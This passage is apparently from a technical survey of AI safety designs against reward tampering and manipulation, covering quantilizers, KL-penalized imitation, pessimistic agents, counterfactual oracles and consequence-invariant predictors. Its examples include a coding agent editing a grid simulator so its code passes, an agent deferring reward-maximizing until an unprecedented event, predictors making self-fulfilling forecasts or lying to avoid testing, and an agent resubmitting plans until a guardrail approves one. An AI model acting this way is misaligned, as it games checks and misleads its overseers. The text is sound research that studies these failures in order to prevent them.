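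$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \tau(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ therefore does at most 100 times the expected harm of the trusted policy. If a careful worker would tamper with a camera in one task out of a million, this quantilizer does so in at most one task out of 10,000, no matter how much reward it would get by tampering. A maximizer that knew how to tamper would do it every time. The bound doesn't require anyone to recognize tampering or know how much harm it does, and it does not weaken as the agent gets better at predicting reward.

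The forum comment *explained simply quantilizers* describes a simple way to approximate a quantilizer by drawing $N$ actions from the trusted policy and taking the best. An action can be chosen only if it is among the $N$ draws, so the probability of choosing it is at most $N\tau(a)$. Taking the best of 100 draws therefore has the same harm bound as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$.

Choosing $q$ is harder. Suppose that honest actions are worth between 0 and 100 points, spread evenly, and that the trusted policy tampers once in 100,000 actions. Tampering earns the highest observed reward but does 100,000 points of harm. The averages per action are:

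| $q$ | Points from honest work | Harm from tampering | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.4 | 100 | −0.6 |
| 0.001 | 99.0 | 1,000 | −901 |

The best $q$ is about 0.14, but designers could calculate it only if they knew how often the trusted policy did harm and how bad that harm was. As $q$ shrinks, the gain soon levels off, but the possible harm keeps growing.

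Everitt and colleagues' 2017 work on corrupted rewards includes a quantilizing agent that needs no human to imitate. It visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Suppose that at most $k$ of $n$ states are corrupt, and that for every $\delta$ at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the states have an intended reward of $\delta$ or more. The chance of settling in a state that is worse than it looks, with an intended reward below $\delta$, is then at most $k/((1-\delta)n)$. The agent's long-run regret per step is therefore at most

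$$1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{k}{(1-\delta)n}\right),$$

which is smallest at $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{k/n}$, where it equals $1 - (1 - \sqrt{k/n})^2$. With two corrupt states out of 100, this is about 0.26, whereas an agent that trusted the highest reading could lose 0.99. With two corrupt states out of four, the bound is 0.91, which guarantees almost nothing. Random choice helps only when corruption is rare.

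### When imitation is the safer choice

The harm bound assumes that observed reward may overstate the value of an action but never understate it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this assumption. If half of a worker's actions do 1,000 points of hidden harm and the other half bring 1,000 points of hidden benefit, the worker does no harm on average. But the harmful half might score higher on observed reward, and a quantilizer would then choose only from that half.

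If observed reward can overstate value without limit but cannot understate it by more than a fixed amount, no strategy has a better worst case than a quantilizer. This is because an adversary who knew the agent's strategy would attach all the hidden harm to whichever action the agent takes most often relative to the trusted policy. A quantilizer limits this ratio to $1/q$ and raises the best-scoring actions to that limit. If the error can be large in both directions, Carey shows that only imitation has any guarantee. If observed reward can understate value without limit but overstates it by at most a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization.

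The forum post *When to use quantilization* argues that the errors probably don't have limits in general, because an AI system's actions could bring astronomical benefits or harms. It recommends quantilization when some fairly common actions are much better than the average one, and imitation otherwise.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a car is meant to reach a finish line but earns reward for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot is meant to hop forward but earns reward for leaning forward. The third is a pinball game where a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the reward in all three tasks, and quantilizers trained on human play did better on the intended measure.

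With $q = 0.01$, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The trained networks only approximated a quantilizer, and they learned from a sample of human play instead of the full distribution, so the results are more informative about practical difficulties than about the theorem.

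### The difference between a person and a model of one

A quantilizer needs to know how likely the trusted policy is to take each action. Nobody knows this about a person, so developers train a model to predict what people do. Language models begin as predictors of human text. Developers then train them for reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original predictor. The usual penalty on a policy $\pi$ is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the imitator $\hat\tau$:

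$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\hat\tau(a)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is infinite if the agent ever does something to which the imitator assigns zero probability. It is also closely related to the quantilizer's limit, because a quantilizer's divergence from its trusted policy is at most $\log(1/q)$, or 4.6 nats for $q = 0.01$.

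Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that an agent can stay close to the imitator and still be far from the person being imitated. Suppose the person never tampers, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives tampering a probability of 1%. The imitation is good by the measure used in training, since the divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that tampers 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. An agent that always tampers has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

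Cohen and his co-authors prove that, for an ideal imitator, collecting more data to reduce its uncertainty helps very little with this problem. Their imitator considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs.

Suppose this imitator has watched someone work for years, but never during a power cut. One explanation is that the person always works carefully. Another is that the person works carefully until the first power cut and then does whatever maximizes reward. Both predict the same behaviour so far, so the data cannot distinguish them. The second explanation starts with less weight only because its program is longer. If its program is $\Delta$ bits longer, its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first.

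An agent can therefore wait for a power cut and then maximize reward, with a total divergence from the trusted policy of about $\Delta$ bits. The extra program has to describe the event, the reward to maximize and a search for a good policy, but "add up the rewards" is a very short description. If $\Delta$ were 20, the divergence would be 13.9 nats in total, or 0.0014 nats per action when averaged over the next 10,000 actions.

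The cost does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so the agent only has to wait for one that is slightly harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

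No computer can run the ideal imitator, and real networks may not have the same bias toward short programs. The theorem is also worrying only if nearly maximal reward is a bad outcome, as it would be for an agent that could secure its own reward channel.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the original model wrote the student's. A separate program measured the sentiment of the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward when they were more positive. They limited the agent's divergence from the original model to a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

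The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, and silence left room for many more replies. The agent used most of its allowance early on. Once the transcript contained a few empty lines, the original model predicted more of them, so continued silence used very little of the allowance. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

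An allowance of 10 nats permits behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and his co-authors doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. So the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the original model of it. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

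The experiment shows that an agent can, with little penalty, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. Neither model was capable enough for the experiment to show the more dangerous part of the argument, in which the agent finds a policy that is simple to describe only because it maximizes reward.

Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that if designers limit this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize observed reward, even if the agent stays close to the person rather than to an imitation.

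### Pessimism about the person

Their remedy is a more cautious imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its explanations of the person, weighted by plausibility. The cautious one gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation gives it. In this invented example, three explanations are equally plausible:

| | Works | Rests | Tampers | Asks for help |
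|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Second explanation | 80% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Third explanation | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Average | 80% | 18.3% | 1.7% | – |
| Lowest value | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

If the imitator averages its models' probabilities for each action, an agent allowed to diverge from it by 4.1 nats could always tamper. No finite allowance is enough if the imitator instead uses the lowest probability that any model gives each action. These lowest probabilities add up to only 80%, so the imitator asks a person for help the other 20% of the time.

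If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator therefore stays within the same divergence of the person. Designers can lower the threshold for plausibility until the true explanation is as likely to be included as they wish, but the plausible explanations will then differ more and the agent will ask for help more often. By an earlier theorem, the sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking is finite, so requests for help become rare in the long run.

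Nobody has built an imitator of this kind for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues say it is an open question how to approximate one efficiently. Several separately trained models could replace the set of explanations, but the guarantee fails if they all make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this substitute where catastrophe is possible.

### Pessimism about the world

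Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already applied the same caution to an agent's beliefs about its environment. Their agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among the models in this set, $\mathcal{M}^\beta$:

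$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in model $\nu$. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent ignores at most the least likely 5% of its beliefs.

Planning for the worst case discourages exploration, so the agent can hand control to a mentor. At each step, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if its own worst-case value is zero.

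The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$ that a program in a chosen complexity class can detect, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, except while the mentor is in control, is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true model, $\mu$. The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the initial weight of this second model divided by that of the true one. Until $E$ happens, both models predict every observation equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the second model in the set, the worst case for causing $E$ is zero reward, so the agent either prefers another action or defers.

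The imitator's problem arose because the data could not refute some hypotheses about unprecedented events. The pessimistic agent relies on the same kind of hypothesis, but it makes the agent avoid such events instead of exploiting them. The designers don't have to describe or even think of an event, provided that the mentor would not cause it.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, $\beta$ must be 0.9999999 to keep the probability of failure below 1%. If the agent first watched the mentor long enough to raise the true model's weight to 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.999995 would be enough. Events that take a long program to detect have a smaller $c_E$ and so require more pessimism.

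Cohen and Hutter also prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The two results depend on each other. As long as the mentor might do much better, the agent keeps deferring and observing the results of the mentor's actions. Eventually all its models agree about those results, so even the worst case for the mentor's policy is close to the truth. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case, so it does at least as well as the mentor. Neither result limits how long this takes.

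Pessimism also matters when an agent is unsure which of the camera and display hypotheses described earlier is true. An ordinary planner may test them by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. A pessimistic agent that finds both plausible assumes the display hypothesis when it evaluates this plan, so it expects little reward from the plan and keeps working. Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal argument and ask for more rigour. One weakness is that an accident could block the camera and raise the reward. This would refute the display hypothesis, and the theorem would not stop the agent from repeating the event because it would no longer be unprecedented.

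### Fixed objectives and limits on capability

These designs all give up some performance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that an objective good enough to make this unnecessary may be impossibly long to specify. In their setting, the objective scores only outcomes, and designers fix it before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then finds the policy that scores highest.

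Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it is below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between two baselines. The first baseline is the value of the best policy that uses no information about the world or about what the designers want. A robot with a randomly initialized network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second baseline, $\bar V$, is the expected value of skilfully optimizing an objective unrelated to what the designers want. A very capable robot might rearrange the whole world for such an objective.

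Let $r^*$ be the intended reward function and $\hat r$ the fixed one that the agent optimizes. The theorem says that to avoid catastrophe, the number of bits of information that $\hat r$ carries about $r^*$ must be at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big).$$

The second factor is the divergence between two biased coins with these probabilities of heads. It measures roughly how much information it takes to pick out one safe outcome. The first factor covers contingencies, because the chosen outcome may turn out to be impossible. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and $p$ is the largest of these probabilities. The symbol $\bar\sigma$ denotes the standard deviation of intended reward under the second baseline.

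How much information the objective needs depends on the values chosen. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$, the second factor is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues consider a much harder case, suggesting that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent, such as its entire future record of prompts and logs, might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion that a safe objective is out of reach depends on these figures, which are illustrative rather than measured.

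The theorem also assumes that the intended rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned one blackout was bad would then learn nothing about a blackout a minute later. A second version of the theorem groups outcomes into clusters with the same reward, and the bound depends on how easily the agent can reach a cluster. Marklund and co-authors argue that this may not help, because similar outcomes may be either all possible or all impossible. But a broad category, such as "the power stays on", is usually much easier to achieve than any particular sequence of events. If human preferences depend mostly on broad categories, the bound could be small.

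Their example of a coding agent for an energy grid fits reward tampering well. The agent earns reward for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages for a while. It also edits the simulator so that its code still passes.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, reach a related conclusion without counting bits. In a finite world where no state is perfect, an objective that is wrong about a single state can lead an unlimited optimizer to catastrophe. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, and its objective is right about three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the one that causes a crash. The example shows that such an error is possible, not that training is likely to produce it. Limiting optimization can make the crash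 unlikely. If a trusted operator would choose the crash setting once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would choose it at most once in 1,000.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can be useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. If some uninformed policies are better than others, then however few bits the designers can supply, some combination of objective and KL penalty strength lets the agent do better than the first baseline. The guarantee is weak because the improvement may be tiny and the theorem doesn't specify which strength to use. The theory also doesn't cover agents whose objective people keep correcting, an approach that Marklund and colleagues consider a promising way to reduce risk without limiting capability.

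### Repeated choices and new ideas

A limit that looks strict for one action can become very loose over many. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten particular steps, and a careful person has a 10% chance of taking each. The person would complete the plan once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer that chooses from the best tenth at every step might complete it every time, if each step scores highest.

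Designers can apply $q$ to whole plans instead, which limits the harmful plan to once in a billion attempts. But this gives up most of the benefit. If each step is worth between 0 and 100 points, spread evenly, a person averages 50 points per step, and choosing from the best tenth at every step averages 95. Choosing from the best tenth of complete ten-step plans averages only about 66. For similar reasons, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the divergence per word. In their experiment, longer conversations with the same total divergence allowance had at least as large a share of empty replies as shorter ones.

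Keeping an agent close to a trusted policy also rules out good ideas that the policy would never produce. If a person would think of some cure once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would propose it at most once in ten billion. The theorem about unprecedented events likewise applies to cures as well as disasters. Raising $\beta$ adds models to the set, which can only lower the agent's worst case and so make it more likely to defer at any given point.

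The pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and one worth ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$. They expect larger gains in practice, because people often miss patterns that their observations make 99% certain, and an agent with $\beta = 0.99$ could use those patterns. Nobody has tested this on a complex task, because the agent is impractical to run unless its set of world models is very simple.

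## Predictors that gain nothing from the effects of their predictions

The agents in the earlier sections choose actions to bring about some outcome. Designers could instead build a system that only makes predictions, which AI safety researchers often call an oracle, and let people decide how to use them. Developers still train an oracle with a score, and when people act on its predictions, they can change the events that determine that score. An oracle could therefore have a use for tampering even though it has no task in the world.

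### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability $p$, the actual probability of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

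A forecast $p$ is self-fulfilling if $f(p) = p$, which happens here at 10%, 60% and 90%. A predictor can honestly report any of these, because each is still correct after people have read it.

Suppose the system loses $(1-p)^2$ points if there is a run and $p^2$ points if there is not. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honesty earns the best expected score as long as forecasts cannot affect outcomes. In this example they can, and the formula gives:

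| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Of the three honest forecasts, 10% and 90% score much better than 60%, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. But the predictor scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one very likely. The measurement channel works perfectly throughout, since the run really happens and is recorded correctly.

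Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, when forecasts affect outcomes, every strictly proper scoring rule rewards dishonest forecasts in some cases. Under fairly mild conditions, a self-fulfilling forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never the best-scoring one. For yes-or-no questions, designers can choose a rule that keeps the dishonesty as small as they like, but accuracy then matters exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. No rule can keep dishonesty arbitrarily small for questions with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

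Another solution is to hold the probability of a bank run fixed while choosing the forecast. The system publishes a forecast, finds out how likely a run has become, and publishes that probability next. Forecasts that start at 50% fall towards 10%, while those that start at 70% rise towards 90%. The final forecast matches the probability of a run that results from publishing it, and it depends on the starting point instead of on which outcome is easiest to predict. This removes the incentive to cause a run, but a high starting forecast can still make one likely.

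### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, break the link between the readers and the score. Their counterfactual oracle gives an answer $o$ about some quantity $F$, such as a company's profit. Occasionally, a random "erasure" $E$ hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the result and scores the answer. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward is therefore

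$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if not, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule. The oracle does best by answering $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it has no readers whenever its answer counts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with the path test, since no path leads from the answer through the actual world to the reward.

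Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits accurately when its forecasts were erased unread, but not when people read them. For example, it would forecast 6 for a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, but publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true once published.

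In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, one in which nobody has read it. How much this matters depends on the question. A safety engineer needs to know what will go wrong if nobody is warned, but an investor wants to know the price after the forecast appears.

The oracle also learns slowly. If one answer in 100 is erased, a million questions produce only 10,000 scored answers. The automatic system must be able to check every answer and be safe from manipulation. An oracle asked whether a medical treatment works learns something useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. People must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then predict a world influenced by the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021)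 proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that the designers consider safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to manipulate people into releasing it, but it can still choose a self-fulfilling answer from the list.

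### The Scientist AI predictor

A counterfactual oracle still earns reward from events after its answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to train a predictor that earns no such reward. The paper is part of the Scientist AI programme, which Bengio and others proposed in 2025 as an alternative to building AI agents.

The predictor $Q$ answers questions of the form "how likely is $y$, given $x$?" Its target is the Bayesian posterior

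$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is a broad prior over causal explanations of the world and $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ observations. The training objective $J(Q)$ is 0 if $Q$ matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. The right answer to each question is thus settled before anyone uses the predictor, and nothing that happens afterwards can change it.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats publishing an answer as an intervention that can change the future, but it never learns from the result during the same training run.

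### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Training is consequence-invariant if the effects of a system's outputs on the world never feed back into what training reinforces. Bengio and colleagues first state this as a ban. The objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing among saved versions of it must not favour a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of using its answers. This excludes:

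- reinforcement learning from later results or from users' approval
- training on the predictor's own published answers and what followed from them
- choosing the checkpoint (a saved version of the network) that made the smallest errors after deployment

The last practice can be a problem even though it looks like ordinary quality control. If a developer tried out several checkpoints on the bank and kept the most accurate, they might keep one that announced that a run was certain. Developers can instead compare checkpoints on the fixed data. They can also add later observations to a larger dataset for a new training run, as long as they record these like any others.

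The formal definition involves shuffling possible futures. Let $\sigma$ be a rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. For example, it might exchange worlds in which a future coin toss lands heads with matching worlds in which it lands tails. Let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that results from applying the same exchange to every question, so that $(\sigma Q)(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$. Then, for every such $\sigma$,

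- a predictor is consequence-invariant if $\sigma Q = Q$
- an objective is consequence-invariant if $J(\sigma Q) = J(Q)$
- a training process is consequence-invariant if, for any two predictors $Q$ and $Q'$, a training step is exactly as likely to turn $\sigma Q$ into $\sigma Q'$ as to turn $Q$ into $Q'$

Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but using the first makes heads more likely and using the second makes tails more likely. An objective that favoured the first for this reason would favour the second if heads and tails were swapped, so it fails the test.

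Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. A predictor that answers 50% to everything is also consequence-invariant, so the property does not imply accuracy. The researchers require the objective and the training process to have this property, but not every predictor produced during training, because a newly initialized network will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

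One of their examples shows how much the property rules out. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward move makes that the actual probability. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two directions as mirror images, so if it forecasts 70% at −3, it must forecast 30% at 3. It therefore cannot steer the number towards 5, which would require forecasts above 50% at both −3 and 3. But it could steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The definition also offers no protection where the past already distinguishes between two outcomes, as it usually does between a bank run and an ordinary week.

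It is still partly unclear how the formal definition relates to the informal ban. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the formal property is difficult to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

### Marking claims with their source

Even without rewards for consequences, a predictor trained on human writing might learn to imitate the goals of the people who wrote it. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat measurements, program outputs and proven statements in the training data as facts. They record almost everything else as a claim that a particular source made at a particular time. If the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the dataset records only that the society made this claim.

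Whether the claim is true becomes a separate, unobserved variable. A second network, the Explainer, generates such variables as possible explanations of what people wrote, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. To explain why a company called its product safe, the predictor has to take into account whether the product is safe. Users can then ask about the product itself instead of what someone would say about it.

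This method depends on the predictor giving "the product is safe" its ordinary meaning, even though nobody observes that variable. Bengio and colleagues argue that training should favour the ordinary meaning because it explains many different records at once. This is plausible for product safety, where test results and accident reports provide independent evidence, but less convincing for questions where the only evidence is what people say. Bengio and colleagues present this claim as an assumption to be tested by experiment. They also specify what the labelling of sources must achieve, but give no algorithm for it. The theorem about evaluation simulators described earlier concerns the same difficulty, which they accept they have only partly solved.

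### What the safety theorem proves

The main theorem concerns a predictor with a guardrail. The designers name a harmful event $H$, and the guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the log-odds of $H$ by a set amount, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$.

A predictor is dangerous if using it with this guardrail still raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a second threshold, as judged by the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues group predictors into bands with similar values of $J$ and define two quantities:

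- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

The probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor by step $t$ is then at most

$$C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the bound is one in a million. The proof just averages over the bands, without using consequence-invariance or the marking of sources. Those are only reasons to expect a small $C_{\text{bad}}$, so the theorem is best read as a statement of what a safety case would have to establish.

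A simpler result is that the trained system becomes safe in the limit of training if the predictor converges to the posterior and the posterior with its guardrail is safe. This doesn't require any assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$, but it doesn't apply to a predictor whose training stops before the limit, as all real training does.

### Three objections

#### Goals that nobody rewarded

Training might produce a network that pursues a goal of its own, even though the objective doesn't include one. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. This is impossible at the exact minimum of $J$, because every answer there matches the posterior. Before training reaches that minimum, no training signal leads towards the required pattern of errors.

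The reply works for reward, since it removes the most obvious reason for such a goal to develop. But a network could answer honestly on nearly every training question and mislead only in rare situations, which would hardly affect its loss. The objective must give some weight to questions about harm, but a finite training run cannot cover every situation in which those questions might come up. Bengio and colleagues also don't start from an existing language model, because they want to keep the predictor from inheriting human-like goals, so developers would have to train it from scratch.

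#### A dangerous predictor by accident

Training is partly random, so it could produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause them severe harm. If 1% of predictors would make any given error and the errors were independent, a fraction $10^{-20000}$ of predictors would make all 10,000.

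This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. But the figure is reassuring almost entirely because it does assume this. Neural networks apply what they learn to many inputs at once, so a single mistaken rule, such as treating agreement with the user as harmless, could produce thousands of these errors together. If 1% of predictors learned that rule, the share would be close to 1%. According to an appendix to the paper, the argument can fail when harmful errors coincide with common kinds of variation between networks.

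The question would be hard to settle by measurement. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. Sampling randomly initialized networks also reveals little about the bands where training ends, because such networks rarely have a low loss.

#### Approximation error

No computer can calculate the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues answer that an approximation may be inaccurate without any motive to steer the world, and that designers can allow for errors by using wide safety margins and withholding uncertain answers. They are right about motives, but a guardrail that underestimates a risk by mistake still lets the harm through, and the paper explicitly excludes uncoordinated mistakes of this kind from its guarantee.

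The margins also depend on the assumption that the predictor is uncertain where it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues prove that, given enough training, the predictor will rarely be confident when the posterior is not, but they assume that its answers converge to the posterior on the questions people ask.

### Choosing between self-fulfilling answers

A consequence-invariant predictor can calculate that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% for the bank would each come true if published. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the predictor, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. For example, it may choose the forecast with the lowest risk of harm, which here is 10%.

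Heitzig would prefer to give the oracle no choice in what it reports, because a capable system might learn to exploit any discretion it has. His oracle reports a set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the set is an interval between the probability without any forecast and the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the bank had a 30% chance of a run without a forecast, the oracle would report 10% to 30%.

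This interval omits the other two self-fulfilling values. Heitzig also describes a version that includes them all, but for the bank it would stretch from 10% to 90%, which would be little use to a depositor. The scaffold's rule gives a more useful answer, but whoever writes the rule decides how to influence the bank's customers.

### From predictor to adviser

People can use a predictor as an adviser by asking what would happen under each available option. This gives the predictor a new opportunity for manipulation if it is scored on the results. Suppose an operation would succeed 70% of the time and a drug 5% of the time. Under the squared-error rule, an adviser that reports these chances honestly leads the doctor to operate, and its expected loss is 0.21. If it falsely claims that the operation never works, the doctor prescribes the drug instead, so the claim is never tested and the expected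 loss falls below 0.05.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that competition can remove this incentive. Two or more predictors forecast the results of each option, and whatever one gains in score the others lose. An option that is easy to predict gives none of them an advantage over the others, so none benefits from steering the choice towards it. In a toy environment, this training kept predictors from learning to manipulate outcomes and reduced manipulation in predictors that had already learned it. Consequence-invariant training instead avoids the problem by not rewarding the predictor for the patient's recovery or for the accuracy of the forecast after treatment.

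### Checking an agent's actions

The predictor can also check what another system proposes to do. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the surrounding software compares these estimates with limits people have set. They present this as one layer of protection alongside restricted permissions, monitoring and independent checks.

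Setting the limits is difficult. If the guardrail blocks any increase of 0.5 or more in log-odds, it blocks an action that raises the risk of an outage from 1% to 2% (an increase of 0.70) but allows one that raises it from 40% to 50% (0.41). Small increases can also accumulate. If 20 approved actions each add 0.4, they could together raise a risk of 0.1% to about 75%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the whole sequence stays safe. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false in a medical emergency.

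The agent again has reasons to influence the world, because the guardrail's verdict becomes part of its measurement channel. An agent that wants its plans approved can try different versions until one passes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors on different versions are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The agent could also hide evidence from the predictor or create misleading evidence, and the predictor's honesty would not prevent this. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built around the predictor to future work. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the guardrail has to be just as intelligent.

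Commercial pressure may also weaken the separation between predicting and acting. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that a question-answering system in a persistent world is already an agent whose actions are text, and that there are strong economic reasons to reduce human oversight. Even without giving the predictor new powers, a company might retrain it to give advice that leads to better results or more satisfied customers. Each such update would reward the predictor for its effects on the world, which consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent.
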